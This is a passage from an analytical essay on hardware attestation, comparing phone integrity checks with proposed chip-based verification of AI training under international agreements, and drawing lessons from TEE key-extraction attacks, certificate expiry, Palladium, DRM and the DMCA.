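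### The case that attestation would help

Gomes starts from the same concentration but reaches the opposite conclusion. Most countries can't train advanced models, and many have no GPUs in local data centres, so they already depend on a few foreign providers. Restricting access to open-weight models would deepen that dependence without removing the risk, because demand would move elsewhere. Gomes points to chip smuggling and to a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools.

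The proposal is to let models circulate widely and build the safeguards into the hardware that trains and runs them, under a multilateral body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. Countries would have a say in the rules and could check whether others followed them. On this view, the power exists anyway, and attestation under joint control would at least make its use visible.

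This reply has merit, but it depends on who sets the policy. Under joint control, a smaller state could check a larger one. If the United States alone wrote the rules for American chips, it could use the same hardware to check everyone else, while its own power would be no easier to check than before. The technology allows either arrangement. The side that owns the chip supply has the least reason to share control of it. A joint body would also still have to trust a chip maker's root key unless it oversaw production.

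Gomes also considers whether the concentration will last. The cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If computing power were becoming a commodity, a permanent system of control designed around a few suppliers might outlast the conditions that justified it. Gomes answers that these savings are in running finished models, and that the hardware for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated. Sastry and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing which computing technologies to control, which makes sense under either forecast.

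### Several verifiers

Adding verifiers may reduce a service's dependence on any single one, depending on how the service combines their results.

| | Any one approval is enough | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier acting alone can | Admit a machine the others would reject | Shut out a machine the others would accept |
| One verifier acting alone cannot | Shut a machine out | Get a bad machine accepted |
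| Better suited to | Admitting phones to ordinary services | Checking a rival's AI data centre |

If a bank accepted either Google's label or an independent verifier's, Google could no longer exclude phones from the bank's app. If a treaty required two rival blocs to sign every report, neither could cover up its own cheating, but each could veto the other's chips. Spreading control therefore requires accepting any one verifier for web access but requiring both blocs' signatures for AI oversight, which is another reason not to run both uses on one system.

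Unified Attestation, a project from several European companies, would give apps an alternative to Google's check. GrapheneOS objected to it in March 2026 and asked makers of privacy-focused apps to boycott it, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). GrapheneOS argues that companies selling phones, whether Google or a European competitor, should not decide which operating systems may run apps. Some users feared that the scheme would shut out community-built systems such as LineageOS.

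The objection is partly right. A small project would still need approval, and the new approvers would be its competitors. But if services accepted either verdict, a project that Google refused could apply elsewhere. The danger is that services would accept only these two schemes. Google's own hardware attestation is more open because each developer can decide which systems' keys to accept, though each has to do that work separately.

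Aarne and Petrie describe a way to require unanimous approval for AI chips. Each chip would pass its data through two security processors built to the same specification, one from each of two blocs, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as the blocs didn't collude. The extra processor would raise the cost of the security hardware, perhaps from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip it protects. The part that compares the outputs would still need a casing that both blocs trusted, possibly several nested enclosures from different blocs.

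Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the protective casing for the other's chips, since each would want a casing that its rival couldn't open. They reject the same swap for the processor inside, because a bloc could plant a flaw in the part that checks operating licences and later use it to restrict its rival's chips. China said it suspected something similar in the H20.

### Open chip designs

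Open designs would let outsiders examine the hardware that everyone has to trust. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip, and Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for data-centre processors. Aarne and Petrie name both as promising foundations, along with seL4, an operating-system kernel with mathematical proofs of its correctness. They expect existing commercial designs to fall short, because chip makers hurry products to market and buyers can rarely judge their security. Open projects have little funding, but governments could provide more.

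Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that it is free of deliberate weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They recommend that rivals work through a design together and justify each choice, so that any unexplained choice stands out. Tamper-proof casings are harder to review than software, because nobody can prove mathematically that a casing will resist a drill.

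Buyers also need to know that the chip they receive matches the published design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors oversee the factories and test a random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand. The formula for random checks of a site's work, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance of testing at least one compromised device, where p is the share of devices tested and n is the number compromised.

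| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Sampling would work well against someone who needed thousands of altered chips to train a forbidden model, but it would do almost nothing against someone who needed only one. Aarne and Petrie say a single compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model. They also want to assign devices to buyers at random, so that someone who sabotaged a batch could not arrange to buy it.

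Publishing a chip's design does not change the policy on which devices are accepted. A phone with a fully published security chip would still fail Play Integrity if Google hadn't certified its operating system. Open designs address the fear behind China's questions about the H20, that the hardware does something its maker denies, but they don't help the Volkswagen owner, whose hardware worked as advertised.

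### Limits on what a checker may ask

Rules about policy would address that owner's problem directly. For AI chips, Sastry and colleagues recommend using controls based on computing power only for risks that justify acting in advance, developing methods that protect privacy, and attaching procedural safeguards to every control. Aarne and Petrie discuss requiring several approvers for any change to the rules that chips enforce, along with a baseline set of rules as a fallback and a bill of rights. Under that arrangement, one government could not quietly turn a reporting system into one that denies access.

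A comparable rule for phones would have public services check a phone's security properties, not whether its maker is approved. A government app could require a locked bootloader, patches from the past year and a known signing key, and accept any operating system that met those requirements. Android's hardware attestation can already report all three. Somebody would still have to maintain the list of known keys and could abuse that position, as GrapheneOS fears the companies behind Unified Attestation would. A published security test that any project can take would leave the list's keeper much less discretion than Google has now, and a project that failed could see why.

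## How attestation fails, and what a shared root changes

A certifier with fair rules and good intentions can still lose a key, overlook a flaw or let a certificate expire. Some of these failures let machines pass that should fail, and others block machines that have nothing wrong with them.

| What breaks | What the checker sees | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret keys leave the hardware | Valid reports from the wrong machine | The maker, by revoking the keys once somebody notices |
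| A maker or a state certifies something false | Valid reports | Only people outside the scheme, because its own checks all succeed |
| Known-bad firmware stays trusted | Valid reports from a machine with a published flaw | The operator, by updating, or the verifier, by raising its requirements |
| Revocation hits innocent owners | Rejected reports from honest machines | The maker, by issuing new keys |
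| A certificate expires or a verifier goes down | Rejected reports, or none | Whoever issues the certificates or runs the verifier |

A report can also mislead because the measurement omits settings that matter. This happened in WhatsApp's system before launch, although the keys and certificates all worked.

### Keys that leave the hardware

Attestation depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. Anyone who obtains a copy of the key can sign false reports about what a machine is running, and the signatures will be valid.

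This has happened with Android phones. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide from a company that makes software for checking phone attestations, explains that some manufacturers failed to protect the keys they installed. A leaked key is useful to someone who has modified their own phone and wants it to pass as untouched. It is poorly suited to mass fraud, because a criminal would need a steady supply of keys that Google hadn't yet revoked, and phishing is cheaper. Keys traded online reportedly stop working within days or a couple of weeks. A leaked key therefore lets some devices pass falsely for a short time, and A-SIT Plus expects little effect on the security of most websites and apps.

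In autumn 2025, teams from Georgia Tech, Purdue University, KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham showed that attackers could also extract keys from data-centre processors. Two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory. The third, TEE.fail, worked on current servers, including those that run Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP confidential virtual machines. All three required physical access to the server, and the equipment for TEE.fail cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

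The attacks let a server's operator read data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). They also exposed attestation keys, which an attacker could use to produce reports that pass every check. NVIDIA's chips lost protection too, because their confidential mode relies on an Intel or AMD processor. An operator could run AI work with no TEE protection while the customer's checks still succeeded. When the researchers announced TEE.fail, The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used it in a real attack.

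Intel and AMD both replied that such attacks fall outside what their products protect against. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Intel confirmed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack affected its recent server chips, and kept the position it had taken on the two earlier attacks. For those, Intel (2025) had declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, and noted that it had described the limits of this memory encryption in 2021. It did recommend an optional mode on newer processors that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

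In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." This is a fair criticism of how companies sell the technology, since customers pay for protection from the cloud provider, whose staff can walk up to the server. The makers' position that physical attacks are out of scope is consistent with their technical documents, which few customers read.

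A repair is unlikely soon. It would require a change to the memory encryption built into the processor, as Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor*. Intel's older version for consumer PCs resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Manufacturers can still choose to address attacks that their official threat models exclude. In December 2025 AMD released firmware updates for a different flaw that also required physical access, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes them as an additional defence against something outside the official threat model. Some attacks don't require physical access. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers in 2026 presented a flaw in AMD's server processors that let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports without it.

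### Physical access in a cloud and under a treaty

A cloud provider has physical access to its machines but little reason to attack them, since exposure would ruin its business. An outsider who wanted a customer's data would have to enter a guarded building, find the right server among thousands and work on it unnoticed. Providers often keep the locations of their data centres secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a paper about certifying software whose developer keeps the code private, therefore recommends running the certifying machines at a host with no reason to cheat either side, such as a cloud provider.

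Under a treaty, the party with the strongest motive to cheat owns the building, employs the guards and can take a server out of service for as long as it likes. Suppose a site has 100,000 AI chips, eight to a server. At $1,000 a set, equipment for all 12,500 servers would cost $12.5 million, or less if the operator reused sets. That is too little to deter a state.

The risk of discovery could deter a state from tampering with the hardware. Designers distinguish tamper-proof hardware, which an attacker can't open successfully, from tamper-evident hardware, which an attacker can't open without leaving signs. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI governance, as it is for the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. Ansari describes the gap between commercial attestation and a version suitable for use against states as "substantial but narrowing". *Verifying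 International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise requires secure boot that nobody can secretly disable. Unless the hardware is also tamper-proof, inspectors would need to make random visits to look for signs of tampering. Protections inside the chip would back up measures around it, such as sealed server cases and cameras.

The main response from industry in 2026 was to let a machine's owner vouch for it. Intel proposed Platform Ownership Endorsements, signed statements that a particular processor belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a July draft for the IETF, sets out the technical format. A customer could use an endorsement to check that the server holding their data belongs to the cloud company they hired, and not to someone else who bought the same model.

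Sakurai's TEE Anchor does the same job for processors from several makers.

1. The organisation reads each processor's unique identifier from data that the chip maker has signed.
2. It signs a certificate containing that identifier and publishes it.
3. The customer carries out ordinary attestation, then compares the identifier in the report with the one in the certificate.
4. If the organisation sells the machine or finds that someone has tampered with it, it revokes the certificate itself, without waiting for the chip maker.

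In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Revocation matters because machines change owners. Intel's endorsements last five years by default, and the draft recommends shorter periods because the format has no built-in way to revoke one early. Otherwise, a server sold in its second year might carry the former owner's endorsement for three more years.

Neither scheme helps if the machines' owner is the suspect. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, but under a treaty the organisation itself is the potential attacker. The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to what inspectors would need. Several independent organisations jointly keep its register, which links processors to physical locations, and registering a machine requires burdensome steps such as having members witness it in person. Sakurai counts that burden as a drawback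 for ordinary companies, but rival states would probably insist on something similar.

### False certificates from a maker or a state

A chip maker can misuse its attestation key even if the key never leaks. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the design of remote attestation doesn't prevent a manufacturer and a spy agency from working together to produce valid attestations for a fake machine. They might not be able to read data already inside a genuine TEE, but they could add a fake one to a network, possibly without anyone noticing.

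This risk is remote for a website, because a government that wanted to pass the site's check could buy a genuine phone. The risk is greater for a private AI service, whose users send their messages to any server that passes the check. A public log of approved software wouldn't expose a fake server, because the server could report the hash of an approved release while running something else.

If companies from one party to an AI agreement make the chips, that party could defeat the whole scheme by certifying its own hidden machines as compliant. The signatures would look valid to the rival's inspectors, and revocation wouldn't help, because the same party would control the revocation list. Inspectors would need evidence that doesn't depend on the maker, such as the network taps that Cankaya proposes or a second root of trust from another bloc.

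### Known-bad firmware that still passes

Manufacturers regularly find flaws in firmware and publish corrected versions, but a verifier may keep accepting the old ones for some time, as Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* shows. On 10 February 2026, Intel disclosed a group of flaws affecting TDX and released new reference data for verifiers.

| Date | A verifier that asks for early data | A verifier that uses the default |
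|---|---|---|
| Before 10 February 2026 | Accepts the old firmware as current | Accepts the old firmware as current |
| 10 February 2026 to 9 February 2027 | Flags the old firmware as out of date | Still accepts it as current |
| From 10 February 2027 | Flags it | Flags it |

The delay gives operators time to update, which may require installing new firmware from the server's manufacturer and restarting the machine, depending on the processor and the fix. Without the delay, customers' checks could reject large numbers of servers on the day of the announcement. But for a year, a server with publicly known flaws can pass as up to date with anyone who hasn't changed the default.

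Google makes a similar compromise for phones, since its strongest Play Integrity label allows security updates up to a year old. This is reasonable for a shop or a bank, because most people whose phones are a few months behind on updates have done nothing suspicious, and turning them all away would cost more than the occasional fraud.

Under an AI agreement, the operator might keep the old firmware on purpose. In the year before the default changed, a flaw that hid 1% of a 100,000-chip site could conceal three runs of 10^25 operations, at 116 days each. Inspectors would have to ask for the early data and agree on a much shorter deadline for updates. They would also need a plan for the days between an announcement and the update, when even an honest operator's reports prove less than usual.

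### Revocation and innocent owners

Revoking a leaked key stops the forgeries, but on many phones it also stops legitimate reports, because manufacturers give the same attestation key to a whole batch of phones. They do this because a unique key would identify the phone to every app that received it. Google (2019) supplied these batch keys to makers of phones with Android 8 or later, and built its own revocation system because it found the usual one too inflexible.

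Suppose 100,000 phones share a key, and someone copies it. If Google revokes the key, 99,999 owners lose their attestation because of one phone. If it doesn't, forged reports keep passing. A-SIT Plus explains that Google weighs the number of affected phones before revoking a key.

PiunikaWeb (2026) collected reports from people whose unmodified Google Pixel 4 and related models had lost Google's certification. Contactless payments stopped working, and erasing the phone and reinstalling Android didn't help. A support agent reportedly told one owner that a bug affected 17,000 users and could not be fixed. A volunteer expert on Google's forum claimed that Google had revoked the phones' cryptographic trust after finding severe security problems in the Pixel 4 range.

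Google has not confirmed that explanation. These phones no longer get security updates, so they would lose the strong integrity label but not the others. But owners reported failing every Play Integrity check, and some even older Pixels reportedly still passed, so age alone doesn't explain the failures. The owners could not fix the problem, and one received an offer of €95 off a new phone.

Newer phones reduce the problem by fetching short-lived certificates over the internet, a system that Android 15 requires manufacturers to support. If a key leaks, its certificate soon expires. However, the phone depends on an online service to keep its attestation working.

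AI chips don't need batch keys, because a regulator wants to know exactly which chip is reporting. NVIDIA already gives each GPU its own key, so revoking one leaked key would affect one chip. The danger comes from a flaw that affects a whole chip model or firmware version. If the maker withdrew trust from a model that a country had installed by the hundred thousand, that country could no longer prove that it was complying. It could switch the chips off at enormous cost, or run them unverified and appear to be cheating. A treaty would have to provide for this in advance, for example by substituting on-site inspections until new firmware was ready. It would also have to decide whether a company in one party's territory could revoke trust on its own.

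### Expired certificates and failed verifiers

Secure Boot blocks unapproved software from running when a computer starts. Certificates that Microsoft issued for it in 2011 began to expire in 2026. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes a hierarchy of keys in which the computer's manufacturer normally holds the top one. The keys below it, one of which belongs to Microsoft, authorise changes to the lists of approved and banned boot software.

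The first certificate expired on 24 June, according to Windows Latest (2026), and the last on 19 October, according to Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026). Microsoft had prepared replacements dated 2023 and sent them to most PCs automatically. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a PC without them still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates, but it can't receive new protections for the early stages of startup, including additions to the list of banned software.

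Expiry therefore leaves known-bad software trusted. BlackLotus, malware that researchers discovered in 2023, used flaws in older Windows bootloaders to get past Secure Boot, even on fully updated computers. Microsoft can ban such a bootloader, but a PC that missed the new certificates won't get the ban.

Collins (2026) reported in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* that in July Microsoft blocked the Secure Boot update on some devices where it had failed, and that older machines whose manufacturers no longer supply firmware may never receive it. Another set of certificates, which PCs use to confirm that they are connecting to the real Windows Update servers, expires in May and June 2027. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) warns that some versions of Windows will need attention from administrators before then.

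Attestation can also fail because a verifier is out of date. On 10 April 2026, newer Android phones switched to a new Google root certificate for attestation. Bayton warns in a guide to the change that any verifier that hadn't added the new root would reject most modern Android phones. It would still accept older phones with factory-installed keys, because those continue to use the old root.

Faults in a verifier's rules can have the same effect. Android Authority's *Google Wallet broken on your Pixel* (2026) reported that in July 2026 an Android 17 bug led Google Wallet to reject some Pixel phones as insecure, although they passed Play Integrity, until Google fixed the problem on its servers. In August, contactless payments stopped working on phones bought in China and used abroad after an update to Google's software. Notebookcheck's *Google Pay suddenly stops working* first suggested a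 possible deliberate ban, then a possible bug or test version, and later reported that Google had apparently reversed the change remotely.

A website can survive such failures by offering a password, a puzzle or a phone call, though it will lose some sales. An outage is harder to handle in an AI agreement. If chips stop whenever they can't get approval, one verifier outage halts every data centre in the scheme. If they keep running, the operator is unsupervised until the verifier returns. A site with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could in theory carry out 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. Signed logs on the chips would mostly solve this, since inspectors could read them after the outage, but a scheme that relied on live answers would still have a gap in supervision.

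Long-lived agreements may also outlast the cryptography they rely on. Ansari notes that chips have their cryptographic methods built in, so if a method becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware.

### One root or two

Outside Apple's own AI service, phones and AI servers don't share a root of trust. To illustrate what sharing one would change, using invented numbers, suppose that separate roots serve web access and AI oversight, and that each has a 2% chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0396, or 3.96%. If a single root with the same 2% chance of failing serves both uses, there is a 2% chance that both break, and otherwise neither does.

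| Arrangement | Both uses break | At least one breaks | Expected broken uses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent roots | 0.04% | 3.96% | 0.04 |
| Two roots with a common weakness | 1.01% | 2.99% | 0.04 |
| One shared root | 2% | 2% | 0.04 |

The expected number of broken uses is the same in every row. Both uses would break in the same year about once in 2,500 years with two independent roots, and about once in 50 years with a shared root.

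The middle row, probably the most realistic, covers two separate roots with a 1% yearly chance that a common flaw breaks both, and a further chance of about 1% that each fails alone. Intel and AMD have separate root keys, but the 2025 attacks broke the protections of both because the two companies encrypt memory in similar ways. The attacks also broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation. Counting root keys therefore overstates how independent the vendors are. Apple's rule that two independent vendors must attest to sensitive components on Google's machines protects users better if the pair is Google and Intel than if it is NVIDIA and Intel.

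If the damage from two failures adds up, it doesn't matter whether they happen together, and a single root is cheaper to run. Pooling money and expert attention might also make it safer. If that cut its yearly risk to 1%, the expected number of broken uses would halve to 0.02, although both would still fail together 25 times as often as with independent roots. But a root that protects both bank accounts and a treaty is a more valuable target, which could raise the risk.

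Joint failures probably do more than double the damage, because a shared root is harder to revoke. With separate roots, a maker that discovered a leak in the AI root could revoke it without affecting people's phones. With a shared root, revoking it would lock millions of people out of their banks, so the maker would be under pressure to wait. While it waited, reports from AI data centres would be worthless as evidence, and the rival states relying on them might know that.

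The same trade-off exists inside a single chip. Ansari compares FlexHEG's guarantee processor, which puts the security functions in one sealed enclosure, with a design that spreads them over thousands of small blocks across the chip. The enclosure is easier to protect physically but is a single point of failure, while the blocks provide redundancy but have no shared casing to keep an attacker out.

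## What DRM and the TPM show

People who distrust attestation often point to digital rights management (DRM) and the TPM, two older technologies that also keep secrets inside machines other people own. With DRM, or copy protection, a film or program arrives encrypted and only approved players have the key. Both technologies have more than twenty years of history, enough to compare early predictions with what happened and to ask which lessons apply to websites and AI developers.

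### Palladium and its critics

In 2002 Microsoft announced a security design for Windows code-named Palladium, which it later renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base. A small protected kernel, the "nexus", would run beside Windows on redesigned PC hardware. In a technical FAQ, Microsoft (2003) described four features.

1. A program could hide its memory from every other program, including Windows itself.
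2. A program could store data that only it, or another program it named, could open.
3. Data could travel from the keyboard to the program, and from the program to the screen, without other software seeing it.
4. The PC could attest to the software it was running, using a key in its TPM.

A film company could have used these features to send films to PCs without letting the owners copy them. The features could have benefited owners too. Seth Schoen's *Trusted Computing* (2003), a paper for EFF, gives the example of a private diary that a virus could steal but not read.

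Schoen thought attestation was the dangerous part, because an owner could refuse to attest but could not change what the attestation contained. At the time, some banks claimed to require Internet Explorer for their websites, but customers got around this by setting other browsers to identify themselves as Internet Explorer. Users of rival browsers did the same when Microsoft's MSN site briefly turned them away. Schoen argued that attestation would prevent this, and that a site could then dictate its visitors' software for reasons unrelated to security, such as making sure they saw its advertising.

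In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson (2003) gave the example of a law firm that wants to stop using Microsoft Office. In 2003 the firm only had to install the new software, train its staff and convert its files. If a thousand clients had sent it locked documents, it would need permission from each of them to move those files. Economists had concluded that a software company is worth roughly what it would cost all its customers to leave, so a company that could lock documents this way would have a strong reason to do so. Anderson warned that by 2008 people might find the cost of turning trusted computing off "simply intolerable".

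Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called the plan "treacherous computing" in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* He feared that people would need a company's approval to install a free operating system, and that a company or government could order every computer to stop displaying a particular document.

Microsoft denied that Palladium would restrict PCs to approved software. It said the nexus would play no part in starting Windows or loading ordinary programs, and that anyone could write programs for the nexus without asking Microsoft. Schoen accepted this and called it a misconception that existing software would stop working. But Microsoft acknowledged that a program could require a signed certificate before it would run. Critics were mainly worried about such requirements in other people's programs and servers, and Microsoft's answer did not rule them out.

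### How the predictions turned out

Microsoft never shipped Palladium in full. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves security project NGSCB*, the company dropped it because its partners were unwilling to rewrite their applications. A Microsoft product manager said in eWEEK's *Microsoft* (2004) that the project was "alive and kicking", but the following year IT World Canada reported that Microsoft had postponed most of it. Microsoft kept support for the TPM and a feature to protect the data on a lost laptop. That feature became BitLocker.

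| Prediction | Made by | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Websites could refuse visitors with unapproved software | Schoen | Google proposed browser attestation in 2023 and withdrew it, but many Android apps use device checks |
| Turning the system off could be intolerable by 2008 | Anderson | Wrong for PCs in 2008 |
| Owners might be unable to install free operating systems | Stallman | Linux still runs on most PCs, but not on iPhones |
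| Word processors could lock documents to one company's software | All three | Rival programs still open ordinary Word files |
| Companies or courts could erase documents remotely | Anderson and Stallman | Amazon deleted copies of Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles in 2009, without using a TPM |
| Cheating in online games would become harder | Anderson and Schoen | Valorant has required a TPM on Windows 11 since 2021, and other major PC games followed in 2025 |
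| The security chip would move inside the main processor | Anderson | Correct for many PCs |

The critics understood the mechanism well, but they expected it to take hold soon on PCs. It took hold first on phones and other closed devices. Microsoft couldn't force other companies to rewrite their software, and PCs vary so much that checking them is hard. If the PCs in use have 1,000 versions of firmware, 20 bootloaders and 50 kernels, a website that checks the TPM's final register value needs a list of 1,000 × 20 × 50 = 1 million good values. Checking the log one entry at a time cuts the list to 1,070, but somebody still has to collect those values from many manufacturers and keep them up to date. Apple doesn't have this problem with the iPhone because it writes all of the phone's system software.

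Stallman has revised his verdict on the TPM twice. In 2015 he called it "a total failure" as a way of enforcing DRM and judged the chips harmless. In 2022 he wrote that TPM 2.0 had made the threat real, and cited Google's Play Integrity. His 2015 verdict was fair, but the 2022 one overstates the chip's role, because earlier TPMs could also sign reports of their measurements and Play Integrity doesn't need a TPM. The larger change was that companies had built verifiers and found developers willing to rely on them in their apps.

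Palladium's failure is a warning for AI oversight schemes that need everyone to change their software. Confidential virtual machines have spread partly because they run ordinary programs. The zero-knowledge protocol for training, by contrast, needs AI developers to make their chips produce the same result every time, which they have no commercial reason to do. However, a government could compel them to do it, while Microsoft could only ask its partners.

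### Windows 11 and online games

For years the TPM was common but optional. PC makers could leave it out and owners could switch it off, as ITPro's *What is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)* explains. In 2021, Windows 11 made TPM 2.0 a requirement. Microsoft justified this as protection against ransomware and attacks by states, and built support for its own cloud attestation service into Windows 11. It offered a way to install Windows 11 without a TPM, but treats such PCs as unsupported. In 2024 Microsoft's Steven Hosking, in *TPM 2.0*, called the chip a "non-negotiable standard" for Windows.

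Those reasons had little to do with games, but game publishers soon relied on the chip. Riot Games has required TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot for its shooter Valorant on Windows 11 since 2021. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) announced that the PC version of Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 would require both, and that Microsoft's servers would check the two settings remotely from the game's launch that November. EA's Battlefield 6 has similar requirements, according to TechRadar's *Activision's Call of Duty Black Ops 7 also has TPM 2.0* (2025). PC Gamer's *Microsoft's updated anti-cheating measures go far beyond Secure Boot* describes the remote check as part of a wider Microsoft effort against cheating. Microsoft owns Activision, so for this game one company makes the operating system, runs the verifier and publishes the product that relies on the result.

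Checking whether two protections are on is much easier than recognising every possible combination of PC software. Since June 2026, players who fail the check have seen a warning and gone into separate matching pools rather than being excluded, according to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026). The same update describes better detection of devices such as the Cronus Zen, which alter a player's controls. Measuring a PC's startup software would not reveal such a device, just as checking a phone doesn't reveal who is holding it. When claims spread online that players could bypass the check, Activision replied that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, Techopedia reports.

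Games are the strongest case for checking PCs even when their owners object, because most players benefit when their opponents can't cheat. Schoen conceded this in 2003. He proposed an "Owner Override", which would let an owner who was physically at the machine choose what its attestation reported. The owner's bank would still detect a virus that replaced the bootloader, but an owner who replaced Windows with Linux could have the PC report Windows. Schoen admitted that the override would make attestation useless against cheating in games, but thought the override was still worthwhile. According to Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, the companies in the Trusted Computing Group resisted the idea.

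On phones, an override would free the owner of a GrapheneOS phone from Google's labels, but it would also free a fraudster who owns a hundred phones. In AI oversight it would defeat the purpose, since the developer owns the chips and could write its own reports. AI oversight needs the feature that Schoen wanted to remove, so his remedy for PCs does not carry over directly to data centres.

The TPM's spread from disk encryption to games suggests that once most data-centre machines have a built-in check, companies will find new uses for it in which the machines' buyers have no say. NVIDIA's location software for its chips is an early example. This can take a long time, since the first TPMs were in PCs nearly twenty years before Valorant required one.

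### Secrets in customers' hands

Critics of DRM make the stronger claim that a secret stored in a product will eventually get out. Film studios encrypted DVDs and gave each licensed player maker keys to unlock them. In 1999 a program called DeCSS, which could decrypt the discs on an ordinary PC, appeared online. One of the people behind it, a Norwegian teenager named Jon Lech Johansen, said he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, which had no licensed player. The studios could leave a compromised key off future discs, but they could not change the discs people already owned.

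The loss of the HDCP master key was more complete. HDCP, which Intel developed, encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen to prevent recording on the way. The keys in every licensed device came from one master key. In September 2010 someone published the master key, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. The scheme could revoke individual devices, but anyone with the master key could now make new keys that were on no revocation list. Intel was left to threaten legal action against people who built unlicensed equipment.

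How far this lesson carries over depends on how much damage one leak does. Suppose there are 10 million devices, and each owner has a one-in-a-million chance of extracting their device's secret. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%. One success defeats DRM, because the first person to extract a film can give it to everybody. If every device has its own attestation key, the same odds produce about ten false devices out of 10 million. Microsoft argued in 2003 that anyone who physically broke into one PC's security chip would compromise only that PC.

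A website can tolerate ten fake phones, but the comparison with DVDs is still useful for phones that share one key across a batch, because one leak then affects thousands of devices. The HDCP case is a better guide to what would happen if a chip maker lost its root key. A maker can store that key securely and keep it out of its products, but HDCP's master key became public even though it never had to be inside a television either.

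The odds for separate owners don't apply in a data centre, where one owner may hold 100,000 chips. If it learns to defeat one, it can defeat as many as it can afford to work on. The 2025 attacks on server processors made that a practical concern. Some AI hardware must also protect a model's weights, and revoking the key of a chip that leaked them won't bring back the stolen copy. Hardware that must keep weights secret therefore faces the same problem as DVD encryption, whereas hardware that only reports on a training run can recover with new keys.

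### The law that outlived the locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, bans bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and bans supplying tools to do so. When the hacker magazine *2600* published DeCSS, the studios sued it under Section 1201. In 2000 a federal judge rejected the argument that the encryption was too weak to qualify for protection under the law, and barred the magazine from posting the program or knowingly linking to copies. An appeals court agreed in 2001. In 2009, ten years after the encryption was broken, another judge stopped RealNetworks from selling a program that copied DVDs to a hard drive.

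The law also discouraged researchers from publishing security flaws. In 2001 the cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had found serious flaws in HDCP but wouldn't publish them, because he feared prosecution or a lawsuit in the United States. The Library of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and one now covers good-faith security research. But exemptions generally cover circumvention, not the sale of tools, so a person may be allowed to circumvent a lock even though nobody is allowed to sell them the tools to do it.

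Anderson noticed that companies had begun combining copyright protection with controls on compatibility. Sony put a DVD encryption algorithm in the PlayStation 2's authentication chips, so it could accuse anyone who studied them of circumventing copy protection. In 2003 the printer maker Lexmark won an injunction against a company whose chips let rival toner cartridges work in Lexmark printers. An appeals court overturned the injunction the following year.

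Most web pages are copyrighted works, so a website could make a similar argument about device checks. Google made nearly this argument in December 2025, when it sued SerpApi, a company that sells data from Google's search results, and claimed that bypassing Google's defences against bots violated section 1201. If courts accept that reasoning for attestation, a person who disguises an unapproved phone could be sued as well as refused access, even after the check has stopped deterring serious fraudsters.

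In AI oversight, such a law would mostly protect the wrong party. Inspectors need independent researchers to attack the hardware and publish what they find, as the teams behind the 2025 attacks did. A law that discouraged this work would leave the flaws for intelligence services to find. It also wouldn't bind a foreign state that had decided to cheat. Any agreement that relies on attested chips would do better to give researchers an explicit right to test them.

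### When the supplier drops the feature

Owners of Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, which hold films in 4K, lost the ability to play them on new PCs because Intel changed its processors, not because anyone broke the copy protection. Licensed playback on a PC relied on SGX, a trusted execution environment that Intel had put in its consumer processors since 2015 and that AMD's processors lacked. Intel removed SGX from its consumer line, starting with the 11th generation of Core processors, but kept it in server chips. CyberLink, which makes the PowerDVD player, advised customers who wanted to watch the discs to keep their older processors. The discs and drives still worked, and people who had downloaded unauthorised copies were unaffected.

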